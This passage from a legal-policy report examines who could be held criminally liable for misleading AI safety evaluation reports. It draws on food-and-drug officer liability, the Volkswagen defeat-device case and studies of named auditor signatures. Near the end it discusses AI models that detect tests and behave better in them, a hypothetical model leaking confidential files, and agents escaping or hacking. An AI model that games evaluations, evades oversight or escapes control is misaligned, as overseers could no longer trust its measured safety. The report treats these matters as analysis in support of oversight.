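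Later courts have often refused to combine employees' knowledge in cases about false statements. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), an appeals court said that judges in securities fraud cases should look at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statement. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a company had promised a nuclear regulator that it had no conflicts of interest, and different employees knew about different business relationships. Another appeals court overturned a verdict under the False Claims Act because the jury could have relied on the employees' combined knowledge. The court thought this would punish a company that had not acted "knowingly" as the Act defines it.

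These decisions do not make split knowledge a complete defence. In a 2008 case about the telecommunications company Tellabs, a federal appeals court gave the example of a carmaker that announces sales of a million vehicles when it has sold none. Someone senior enough to know better must have approved such a dramatic falsehood. Similar reasoning would apply to an AI developer that claimed to have run a biology test that never took place. The 41% score is a much less obvious falsehood, so a court could not infer from the sentence alone that a senior person knew it was misleading.

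Knowledge split among employees would therefore matter most under the FRONTIER Act's "knowingly" standard. A court that followed *Bank of New England* could combine what the tester, the writer and the researcher knew, but if it followed the later cases, the developer would probably escape liability. Under SB 53, the state would not need to find one employee who knew everything. It could argue that a reasonable developer would have told the policy writer about the refusals before publishing the result, so the good-faith exception did not apply.

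Before the report came out, a signatory with a duty to inquire would have to ask the tester how the model had performed and the researcher whether users could get past its refusals. If they answered honestly, one person would know all the important facts and could correct the sentence. If the signatory then published it unchanged, the government would no longer need to combine different people's knowledge.

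A duty to inquire would make it easier to prove that a signatory failed to ask, but carelessness would not automatically count as knowledge. A signatory who forgot to speak to the tester might only be negligent, while one who heard that there was "a problem with the refusals" and then cancelled the meeting would be much closer to wilful blindness. The law that created the duty could also directly penalise a failure to inquire, without requiring proof of what the signatory suspected.

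The duty could also protect an honest developer. If the signatory asked the right questions and kept the answers, but a tester had given false information, those records would help the company show that it acted reasonably and in good faith. Without them, the company might have to reconstruct years later what three employees had known and why they had never spoken to each other.

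## Can an executive be convicted without knowing of the violation?

In US food and drug law, a court can convict an executive who took no part in a violation and knew nothing about it. Prosecutors must show that the executive had the power to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. Lawyers call this rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine. If it applied to AI safety submissions, prosecutors could convict someone who had the authority to prevent or correct a misleading report and failed to, without proving that any employee knew it was misleading.

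### Dotterweich's drug shipments

Joseph Dotterweich ran the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them across state lines under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping one adulterated drug and two misbranded ones (a drug is misbranded if, for example, its label is false or misleading). They offered no evidence that he knew of the adulterated shipment. The jury convicted him on all three counts but could not agree on a verdict for the company.

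In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to restore an executive's conviction. An appeals court had reversed the conviction because it thought Congress had normally meant to punish only the company. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with a "responsible share" in an unlawful shipment commits the offence. It also cited a congressional committee's complaint that some manufacturers treated fines as a licence fee for an illegitimate business. SB 53's low maximum penalty is open to the same complaint.

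The Court refused to define which employees have a responsible share. It left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries, so an employee cannot be sure in advance whether the rule covers them.

The food and drug law offers one way to avoid this risk. A dealer who receives a drug in good faith is immune if the supplier has signed a guaranty, including a name and address, that the drug is neither adulterated nor misbranded. Giving a false guaranty is itself an offence, so the person who signed it bears the risk. A legislature could similarly protect an AI executive who relied in good faith on a signed statement from an outside tester.

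### Park's warehouses

John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970, the FDA wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, its inspectors found rat and mouse droppings in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to him again. Park consulted the vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated food.

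Acme pleaded guilty, and Park went to trial. He testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive, but he admitted that the company's system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction 6–3. Prosecutors must prove that the company broke the law, that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the officer failed to do so. A senior title is not enough. Prosecutors did not need to prove that Park knew about the mice in Baltimore, but the Philadelphia letter showed that he already had reason to doubt his system of delegation, which was evidence that he should have been looking for them.

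An officer has a defence if preventing the violation was "objectively impossible". The officer must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to act. Running a very large company is a weak excuse. The Court observed that even if one person could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, that person might still be able to keep 16 warehouses basically clean.

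An executive who blames a subordinate can still be convicted. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), a superior had ordered a warehouse janitor to deal with mice, but a month later the janitor had done nothing. The appeals court upheld an executive's conviction because it expected officers to anticipate and make up for their subordinates' failures.

The basic offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. The food and drug law sets a fine of up to $1,000, but general sentencing law now allows up to $100,000 for an individual, or $250,000 if someone died. The offence becomes a felony, normally with up to three years in prison, if the person has an earlier conviction under the same law or acted with intent to defraud or mislead. Subject to Inquiry (2025), a legal blog, explains that this intent can be to mislead FDA as well as consumers. An officer who failed to notice contamination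 would face the misdemeanour, while one who shipped the food and hid the contamination from an inspector could face the felony.

### Purdue, Quality Egg and Peanut Corporation

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding of the painkiller OxyContin. It admitted that some supervisors and employees had fraudulently marketed the drug as less addictive than other painkillers. Its president, Michael Friedman, chief lawyer, Howard Udell, and former medical director, Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible officers, without admitting that they knew of the false claims. The three paid $34.5 million between them and received probation and community service.

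The US health department then excluded them from federal health programmes such as Medicare for 12 years. Like debarment, this made it very hard for the drug industry to employ them. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the department could exclude them because the facts behind their convictions involved fraud, even though their own offence did not require fraud and prosecutors had never proved that they knew about it. But the court sent the case back because the department had not properly explained why the exclusion should last so long.

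The doctrine can also lead to prison. Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made about 56,000 people ill. The government accepted in the plea agreements that its investigation had found no one at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated when they were sold. Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour, and in 2015 a judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

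The DeCosters argued that the Constitution did not allow prison for a violation they had not known about. An appeals court rejected this by two votes to one in 2016, reasoning that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for what others had done. The evidence of carelessness was strong. Tests had repeatedly found salmonella in the company's barns, and inspectors later found rodents and large piles of manure. One of the two judges in the majority wrote separately that he upheld the sentences because the DeCosters had been negligent, so the case is weaker support for imprisoning a careful executive.

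Stewart Parnell ran Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that health officials linked to nine deaths. The company had sent customers certificates stating that its peanut products had passed salmonella tests when the results were positive or nobody had done the tests. A jury convicted Parnell of fraud, conspiracy and other felonies in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

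Those certificates are probably the food industry's closest equivalent to an AI evaluation report. Prosecutors did not need the responsible corporate officer doctrine to punish Parnell for them, because they had emails and testimony showing that he knew. The doctrine matters more in cases like the DeCosters', where prosecutors could not prove knowledge.

### Is it fair?

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, objected that guilt is personal. He argued that courts should not convict people for acts they neither joined nor knew about unless Congress has clearly required it. Later, in 1948, the Senate voted to narrow the offence to wilful violations and gross negligence, but negotiators from the two houses removed the change.

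Justice Potter Stewart dissented in *Park* on due process grounds. He accepted that an officer could be guilty through negligence, but thought the trial judge had never told the jury what conduct to look for. The judge had instructed jurors to decide whether Park had a "responsible relation" to the situation. Stewart considered this circular, like telling them to convict Park if they concluded he was guilty. Such a vague standard makes it hard for a defendant to prepare a defence.

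The majority in *Dotterweich* conceded that the law would sometimes be harsh, but reasoned that someone had to bear the risk. Executives can at least find out what the law requires, while the public is as helpless as a patient who cannot test a pill before swallowing it. In *Park* the Court added that people volunteer for senior positions in businesses that affect public health. These arguments are convincing when an executive could find the problem with ordinary effort, as with mice in a warehouse. They give little reason to punish someone for a danger that no competent person would have discovered, which is partly why the impossibility defence exists.

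Officials have used the doctrine sparingly. The food-safety lawyer Marler, in *Under U.S. v. Park, why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO?*, calls the case "seldom used". Hogan Lovells' *White House issues executive order limiting criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses* reports that FDA has generally tried to apply the doctrine where there were aggravating factors. This makes unfair convictions less likely, but the law does not require any aggravating factor, so a careful executive still has to rely on officials' restraint.

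### The 2025 executive order

*Executive Order 14294* (2025), issued by President Donald Trump on 9 May 2025, describes strict liability crimes as "generally disfavored" and directs federal agencies to consider civil or administrative penalties instead. It says prosecutors should focus on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful. The order argues that federal regulations fill more than 175,000 pages, far more than any citizen can read, and that such rules favour large companies with expensive lawyers.

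The order did not abolish the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It applies to federal regulations with criminal penalties, whereas Park's offence comes from an Act of Congress, which a president cannot repeal. Defendants also cannot enforce the order in court. Law firms disagreed about its likely effect. Faegre Drinker's *Is this the death knell of strict liability crimes* suggested that FDA might have to justify strict liability cases or start looking for proof of intent, while Latham & Watkins (2025) thought the practical effects might be limited.

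FDA's parent department has since published a policy on when to refer cases to the Justice Department. Reed Smith's *HHS announces policy on criminal referrals for regulatory violations* dates it to 24 June 2025. The executive order had asked for such policies and listed factors for agencies to weigh:

- the harm or risk of harm;
- what the person could have gained;
- whether the person had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry;
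- whether the person knew that the conduct was unlawful.

The Justice Department published its own notice under the order, according to PolicyRisk. In 2025 it also closed its Consumer Protection Branch, which had handled criminal food and drug cases, and moved the work to other offices. In January 2026, Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) still said only that the order "may" have particular significance for FDA-regulated industries. The order's effect is hard to measure because officials rarely announce the cases they decide not to pursue.

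The order would probably help an AI executive less than a small food producer. The head of a frontier developer has specialised knowledge and a lot to gain from a release, which both weigh towards prosecution. The order also exempts laws related to national security, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force has described disclosing AI incidents as a national security obligation. But if an agency proposed an AI regulation that carried a strict liability crime, the order would require extra White House review.

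### What would the AI offence be?

The doctrine determines who is liable for an offence that a company has already committed, but it does not create the offence. Shipping adulterated food is a federal crime even if nobody knew about the contamination, but no federal law makes it a crime to publish an inaccurate system card by mistake. SB 53's penalties are civil, and section 1001 covers only knowing falsehoods.

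A legislature would therefore have to write a new offence first. Misbranding is the closest model, because a false description is enough to make the product unlawful to sell. A law could treat the system card as the model's label and forbid a developer to release a model with a materially false card. Prosecutors could then charge the executive who had authority over the card. The fairness of such a law would depend largely on which faults it covered:

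| Fault in the system card | Could a responsible officer prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A score does not match the test logs | Yes, by having someone recount it |
| The card describes a test environment as isolated, but a setting was wrong | Usually, by having staff check the settings before the test |
| The card omits that refusals counted as wrong answers | Usually, by making staff list every choice that could change the conclusion |
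| A score is wrong because an outside benchmark contains errors | Rarely, until someone publishes a correction |
| Staff sincerely judge a model to be below a threshold and are wrong | Often not, if existing tests cannot reveal the ability |

Food safety differs most from AI on the last two faults. Inspectors could see the droppings in Acme's warehouse, and warehouse managers already knew how to keep mice out. But no one has a reliable way to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. METR, for example, could not get a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. An executive charged over a model's hidden ability could argue that no available test would have revealed it, which is close to the defence of objective impossibility.

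A prosecutor could reply that the executive was free to delay the release. That is nearly always true, so if courts accepted this reply, the impossibility defence would almost never succeed. A better argument would be that the executive could have admitted the uncertainty. "We found no evidence of this ability, but our tests may have missed it" remains true whatever the model later does. Strict liability for false statements would therefore encourage companies to write such sentences. That would be an improvement where the evidence is weak, but executives might also remove firm conclusions that the evidence supports.

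Supervising AI agents raises a similar problem. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies use other AI systems to monitor them instead. An executive might use this testimony to argue that preventing an escape was impossible. But Park could not personally watch his warehouses either, and the Court expected him to have a system that worked. The attack on Hugging Face could also count as a warning, as the Philadelphia letter did. OpenAI's executives, and perhaps those of its rivals, could no longer easily claim that an escape during testing was unforeseeable.

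### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would punish missing safeguards rather than inaccurate reports. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The operator of an agent would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Congress is not known to have voted on the bill.

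The senators were responding to a gap in existing law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, generally covers people who break into computers intentionally. Intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out. At the September hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that requiring proof of intent could limit hacking laws, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Participants in a later discussion, covered in Keith's *Panel* (2026), cautioned against automatically assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law.

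The bill's standard for developers is between those positions. "Reason to know" covers a company that ignored obvious signs, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the company actually knew. But a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable merely because an agent got past them. Under *Park*, reasonable care is not formally a defence, although an officer who had taken every available precaution might be able to show that preventing the violation was impossible.

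Prosecutors could often prove "reason to know" from the developer's own evaluation reports, such as OpenAI's "high" cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. Most cases against frontier developers would therefore probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The bill could also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly or understate the results, because an accurate report that a model is good at hacking would become evidence against a company that later failed to contain it. Skipping the tests would be a poor defence, though, if similar models were already known to hack.

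Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". But the bill places its duty on the developer, which is normally a company. To convict its chief executive, prosecutors would probably have to prove that the executive took part in the failure to add safeguards, or persuade a court to extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine to hacking law. Courts have mostly used the doctrine for laws that protect public health and the environment, so they might refuse unless Congress clearly told them to.

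Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, as well as the company. Among other things, the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, according to Dickinson Wright. The case is civil, so Altman does not risk a conviction.

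## Who was punished in the Volkswagen emissions case?

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated official pollution tests. US and German prosecutors have charged dozens of people, from engineers to the chief executive. The main charges were fraud and conspiracy, so, unlike in Park's case, the outcome usually depended on what each person knew and when.

### How the software beat the test

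In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits and still build a car that enough Americans would buy, so they decided to cheat.

The official test is run on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The car follows a published drive cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds and stops. Volkswagen's software recognised that sequence and switched on the full emission controls, so the car passed. On the road, the software cut the controls back sharply, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Such software is called a defeat device.

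Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only after detecting a test. They also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because a driver has little reason to steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen made these changes to cars already on the road through a software update, and told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

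### Where the false statements came in

Volkswagen needed approval from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) for each model year. For every year from 2009 to 2016, employees falsely certified that the cars met the standards. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy* adds that they repeated the lie in meetings with both agencies over more than eight years. Volkswagen also told US customs that each of nearly 590,000 imported cars complied with environmental law.

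The test scores may well have been accurate, since the cars ran cleanly on the rollers. But the conclusion that the cars complied was false, and the important omission was the software. A signatory who compared the scores with the laboratory's records would have found nothing wrong. The 41% score in the hypothetical biology test had the same weakness.

Outside researchers found the problem by testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions with portable equipment, and the university published its results in March 2014. One of the two Volkswagens tested emitted up to 35 times the legal limit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Volkswagen AG Charged with Conspiracy and Wire Fraud*. The researchers did not need to see the software to discover this, but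 the result alone did not prove that anyone had cheated.

For more than 18 months, CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions about the difference, and employees answered with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. By the summer of 2015 the regulators were threatening to withhold approval for the 2016 models. Executives approved a script for a meeting with CARB on 19 August that would have kept the defeat devices secret, but an employee ignored it and answered a direct question truthfully. On 3 September, Volkswagen officially admitted using the devices.

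The regulators' threat worked because Volkswagen could not sell the new cars without their approval, which AI developers in California do not need.

### The company and two employees in the United States

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. That is about $4,700 for each car it had sold in the United States with the software. It also accepted an independent monitor for at least three years and paid $1.5 billion to settle related civil claims.

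The obstruction charge was for destroying documents. Prosecutors alleged that at least 40 employees took part, according to paNOW's *6 VW employees indicted in emissions scandal; VW fined $4.3B*. A duty to keep test records would do little to help investigators if employees were willing to destroy them, although it would make the destruction a separate violation.

The engineer James Liang calibrated the defeat device to recognise the US drive cycles. In 2008 he moved from Germany to California to help launch the cars. He pleaded guilty in September 2016 to one count of conspiring to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. In August 2017 a federal judge in Michigan took his cooperation with investigators into account and sentenced him to 40 months in prison. The Wall Street Journal's *VW Engineer Is Sentenced* (2017) reports that he was also fined $200,000.

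Oliver Schmidt dealt with regulators for Volkswagen. He managed its environment and engineering office in Michigan from 2012 until early 2015, then returned to headquarters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison* states that he first learned of the defeat device in the summer of 2015. That August he met US regulators twice, on management's instructions, and tried to get more cars approved without revealing why their road emissions were so high.

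US authorities arrested Schmidt in Miami in January 2017 during a visit. He faced 11 felony counts and up to 169 years in prison, according to Fortune (2017), but prosecutors dropped most of the counts when he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and a violation of the Clean Air Act. In December 2017 the judge who had sentenced Liang gave Schmidt 84 months in prison and a $400,000 penalty.

Schmidt's sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, although Schmidt joined the deception in its last months and Liang had helped to create it. But Liang had helped the investigators, while Schmidt admitted obstructing justice, so the difference does not prove that courts consider lying to a regulator worse than building the device.

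### The chief executives

Martin Winterkorn ran Volkswagen from 2007 until September 2015. In May 2018 US prosecutors announced that they had charged him with conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud. They allege that he first heard of the cheating in May 2014, when a senior manager, Bernd Gottweis, wrote a one-page memo about the road tests. Gottweis warned that Volkswagen had no well-grounded explanation for the results and that the authorities would probably look for test-recognition software. Another executive attached the memo to a cover note to Winterkorn.

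A memo addressed to a chief executive does not prove that he read it. Prosecutors make a more serious allegation about a meeting on 27 July 2015. They say that employees gave Winterkorn a PowerPoint presentation on how the company was deceiving US regulators, and that he agreed to continue. He denies responsibility. iDNES.cz's *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate* reports his claim that he learned of the software only shortly before US authorities exposed it.

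No court has decided who is right. Germany does not generally extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union, so Winterkorn has not stood trial in the United States. His German trial for fraud and market manipulation began in September 2024 but stopped after a few days of hearings when he had an accident. In July 2025 the court in Braunschweig "provisionally terminated" the case because of his health, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* on 24 November 2026 that it was still unclear whether the trial would ever resume.

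Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's luxury brand Audi, is the most senior person convicted so far. His offence came after the cheating was exposed. A Munich court found that he must have known by July 2016 that the emission figures might have been manipulated, yet he let sales of the affected cars continue until early 2018. He pleaded guilty under an agreement with the judge and prosecutors. In June 2023 the court gave him a 21-month suspended sentence and ordered him to pay €1.1 million, according to TRT World's *Former Audi boss convicted of fraud in diesel emissions scandal*. The conviction became final in December 2025.

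Stadler committed fraud by continuing to sell cars after he had reason to doubt the claims about their emissions. He did not have to write the original falsehood himself. An AI executive could be in the same position after learning that a published evaluation report was unreliable.

The Munich court convicted two other Audi employees with him. Wolfgang Hatz, the former head of engine development, received a suspended sentence of two years and a €400,000 fine, according to WardsAuto's *German Courts Hand Down Rulings in Dieselgate Cases*. Giovanni Pamio, an engineer, also received a suspended sentence and a fine. A second Munich trial, of two former members of Audi's management board and two engineers, had begun by February 2026.

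### The four managers in Braunschweig

On 26 May 2025 the Braunschweig court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). The trial had lasted almost four years, with 175 hearing days.

Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison, more than prosecutors had requested. Matussek reports in *Four ex-VW managers convicted in Germany over diesel scandal* that the judge said Hadler's superiors listened to him and that he "had the capacity to stop things". The judge's reasoning resembles the test in *Park*, but the German court also found that Hadler knew about the fraud. Hanno Jelden, a former head of powertrain electronics, received two years and seven months. He had attended the 2006 meeting where employees decided to go ahead with the software.

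The other two received suspended sentences. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the board member responsible for developing Volkswagen-brand cars, had been the highest-ranking of the four but received the shortest sentence. The judge said the evidence showed only that he learned of the cheating in 2013. US prosecutors allege that engineers explained it to him a year earlier. Thorsten D., a department head whose full name the German press does not publish, got credit for cooperating early and for being the first to admit to US authorities that the defeat device existed.

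All four verdicts were still under appeal in late November 2026, so none is final. The table counts from the year in which each offence allegedly or admittedly began to the year of the first judgment:

| Defendant | Role | Main charge | Outcome | Years to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Manufacturer | Conspiracy, obstruction, false import statements (US) | Guilty plea; $2.8 billion criminal penalty | 11 |
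| James Liang | Engineer who calibrated the device | Conspiracy (US) | Guilty plea; 40 months in prison | 11 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Manager who dealt with US regulators | Conspiracy and Clean Air Act violation (US) | Guilty plea; 84 months in prison | 2 |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Fraud (Germany) | Guilty plea; 21 months suspended and €1.1 million | 7 |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development | Fraud (Germany) | 54 months in prison; under appeal | 18 |
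| Hanno Jelden | Head of powertrain electronics | Fraud (Germany) | 31 months in prison; under appeal | 19 |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Board member for development, Volkswagen brand | Fraud (Germany) | 15 months suspended; under appeal | 12 |
| Thorsten D. | Department head | Fraud (Germany) | 22 months suspended; under appeal | At least 10 |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of Volkswagen | Conspiracy and wire fraud (US); fraud and market manipulation (Germany) | No verdict; German case halted | None after 12 |

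Many other people have not had a verdict. Four more fraud trials were under way in Braunschweig by 24 November 2026, with hearings planned until December 2028. One of these trials originally involved eleven people, but prosecutors dropped the cases against eight in return for payments. One of the eight was reportedly a former head of Volkswagen's American group, who paid €48,500, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*.

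The four convicted managers call themselves scapegoats. *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (dpa-AFX, 2025) reports the judge's view that other people had also played key roles and that prosecutors had never charged some of them. He also said that his court would probably not have dropped some of the other cases, and that one witness had "shamelessly lied" to it. Prosecutors have since opened 34 cases over alleged false testimony.

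### Rank, borders and delay

Seniority did not consistently protect managers. Hadler was close enough to the engineering to know about the device and senior enough to stop it, and he received the longest German sentence. Neusser rose higher but learned of the cheating later. The evidence against Winterkorn, the most senior of the three, consists largely of what others allegedly sent or told him. If he had signed a statement each year that he had asked whether any software responded to test conditions, prosecutors would have had a more definite claim to check. But the statement could not have made him fit for trial or changed Germany's extradition rules.

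The top executives also bore only part of the financial liability. In 2021 Volkswagen agreed to a settlement with former executives and their insurers worth more than €288 million. Winterkorn was to pay €11.2 million of this and Stadler €4.1 million, although lawyers for the shareholders who challenged the deal put the damage attributed to Stadler at about €300 million. Volkswagen said Stadler could not afford more. cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* reports that in October 2026 a German appeals court ruled against Stadler's part of the deal because shareholders had not received enough information about his wealth. The court had not yet decided on Winterkorn's part. A law that made AI executives pay for the harm caused by a false report would be limited in the same way, since few people can cover such losses.

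Whom the US could punish depended more on where people were than on their rank. By May 2018 US prosecutors had charged nine people and convicted two, Liang, who lived in California, and Schmidt, who had travelled to Florida. Hadler, Neusser and most of the others stayed in Germany. A US law that required AI executives to sign safety submissions would similarly be hard to enforce against a signatory living abroad. The law could require a US-based signatory, but a foreign developer might then choose a local manager who knew little about how the model was built.

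The German court reduced all four sentences because the prosecution had taken so long. Some of the delay came from the pandemic, the number of defendants and their decision to contest the charges, whereas Liang and Schmidt pleaded guilty. If an AI case were delayed as long, the verdict would come long after the developer had withdrawn the model, and witnesses would be trying to remember how they had run a particular test.

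### Signing a false certificate and designing the fraud

Liang admitted that his co-conspirators had falsely certified the cars every year. Prosecutors did not need to show that he had signed anything, because he had joined the plan and built the software used to carry it out. The German convictions also depended on the defendants having taken part in the fraud or failed to stop it. A signature requirement would therefore have added little to the case against the people who designed the software.

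Schmidt's career shows how an honest person might have signed a false certificate. Prosecutors originally alleged that he helped hide the defeat device after the 2014 road tests. But according to his guilty plea, he ran the office that dealt with US environmental rules for about three years without knowing about the device. If that account is right, he could have signed a false certificate in 2013 believing it was true.

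A duty to inquire might not have helped him much, because he would have had to ask the engineers, who were part of the conspiracy and had a strong reason to lie. Still, a specific question would have been harder to avoid than a general assurance of compliance. The form could have asked, for example, whether any software changed the emission controls when it detected a test. More employees would then have had to lie in writing, and one might have refused. The employee who ignored the script in August 2015 told the truth when CARB asked directly, although by then the company was under great pressure.

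### When nobody designed the cheating

An AI model can behave differently during a test even if nobody wrote code to make it do so. Test scenarios are often slightly artificial, and a model may detect details such as an implausible company or an unusually convenient chance to break a rule. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that awareness of being tested made some models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Those models could therefore look safer in tests than they are in ordinary use. The same concern applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which expressed suspicion that they were being tested.

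Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 simulated office tasks, and it leaks confidential files in two of them. The head of testing checks the logs and signs for a rate of 0.2%. If the model recognised most of the tasks as tests, the rate among real customers could be much higher. Yet the head of testing signed a correct figure in good faith, and no engineer did what Liang did. Prosecutors would have no conspiracy to uncover, and the threat of punishment could not have persuaded anyone to disclose the problem, because nobody knew about it.

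Once a developer's staff notice that the model often writes in its reasoning that a task looks like a test, a report that leaves this out starts to resemble Volkswagen's answers after the 2014 road tests. A signatory could catch the omission by asking the testers whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. A "no" would be weaker evidence than a "yes", because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

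AI developers can use a version of West Virginia University's method by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, within the limits of customers' privacy. This should work for common faults, such as inventing facts, but it is less useful for the most dangerous ones. A diesel car produces exhaust on every trip, so measurements from two Volkswagens were enough to reveal the gap between emissions in tests and on the road. Very few customers will give a model a realistic opportunity to sabotage safety research or help build a weapon. Anyone could also buy a Volkswagen and test it, but outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally.

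A developer could also build a true defeat device by deliberately training a model to behave well whenever it detects a test, though no developer is known to have done this. A less deliberate version is easier to imagine, in which staff train a model on scenarios that closely resemble its safety tests and it learns to behave well mainly in those situations. The head of testing could not honestly promise that the training had no effect on the model, but could check the training records and attest to whether staff had used such scenarios.

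## Does naming a responsible person make reports more accurate?

Court cases like Volkswagen's are poor evidence on whether naming a person prevents false statements, and studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could not separate the effect of requiring a signature from the effects of the other 2002 reforms. Researchers have come closer to an answer by studying rules that made auditors put their own names on their work, and by running experiments on signing forms. Britain has also assigned named responsibilities to senior bankers for a decade.

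### Naming the auditor

The engagement partner is the person who leads an accounting firm's audit of a company. British law requires that partner to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies just before and just after the change. It also compared them with matched companies in the United States and other European countries over the same period.

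Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so researchers look for signs of manipulated accounts. In the first year of signatures, companies had lower abnormal accruals (the discretionary part of profit), which had also fallen after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, a target that managers often stretch the accounts to reach. Auditors objected to something in the accounts more often. Audit fees rose, perhaps because partners did more work or because they charged for the personal risk. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (Liu, 2017) found that British financial analysts had better information after the change, partly because audits had improved.

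In 2009 the US audit regulator considered requiring audit partners to sign reports personally, but accounting firms objected that this would expose partners to lawsuits without improving their work. Under the eventual compromise, American partners still sign in the firm's name. Since 31 January 2017, the firm has also named the partner on a separate form, filed up to 35 days later, and the regulator publishes that form on its website.

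*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers the first year of the American rule, with data on 2,203 to 3,226 companies depending on the measure. Chan Li also worked on the British study. In a simple comparison with the previous year, accruals improved and audit fees rose, but auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls looked wrong more often.

To test whether these changes would have happened anyway, the researchers used two main control groups: companies that had already identified their audit partner in published records of shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed shortly before the rule began. Compared with these groups, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, but the other eight measures of quality showed no significant change. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not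 relative to the other group.

Too small a sample is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two countries, though it can hide a real improvement. Carcello and Li estimated that accruals, measured as a share of a company's assets, fell by 4.1 percentage points in Britain. The American data were consistent with anything from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.4 points, a range that includes a small benefit but not one as large as Britain's.

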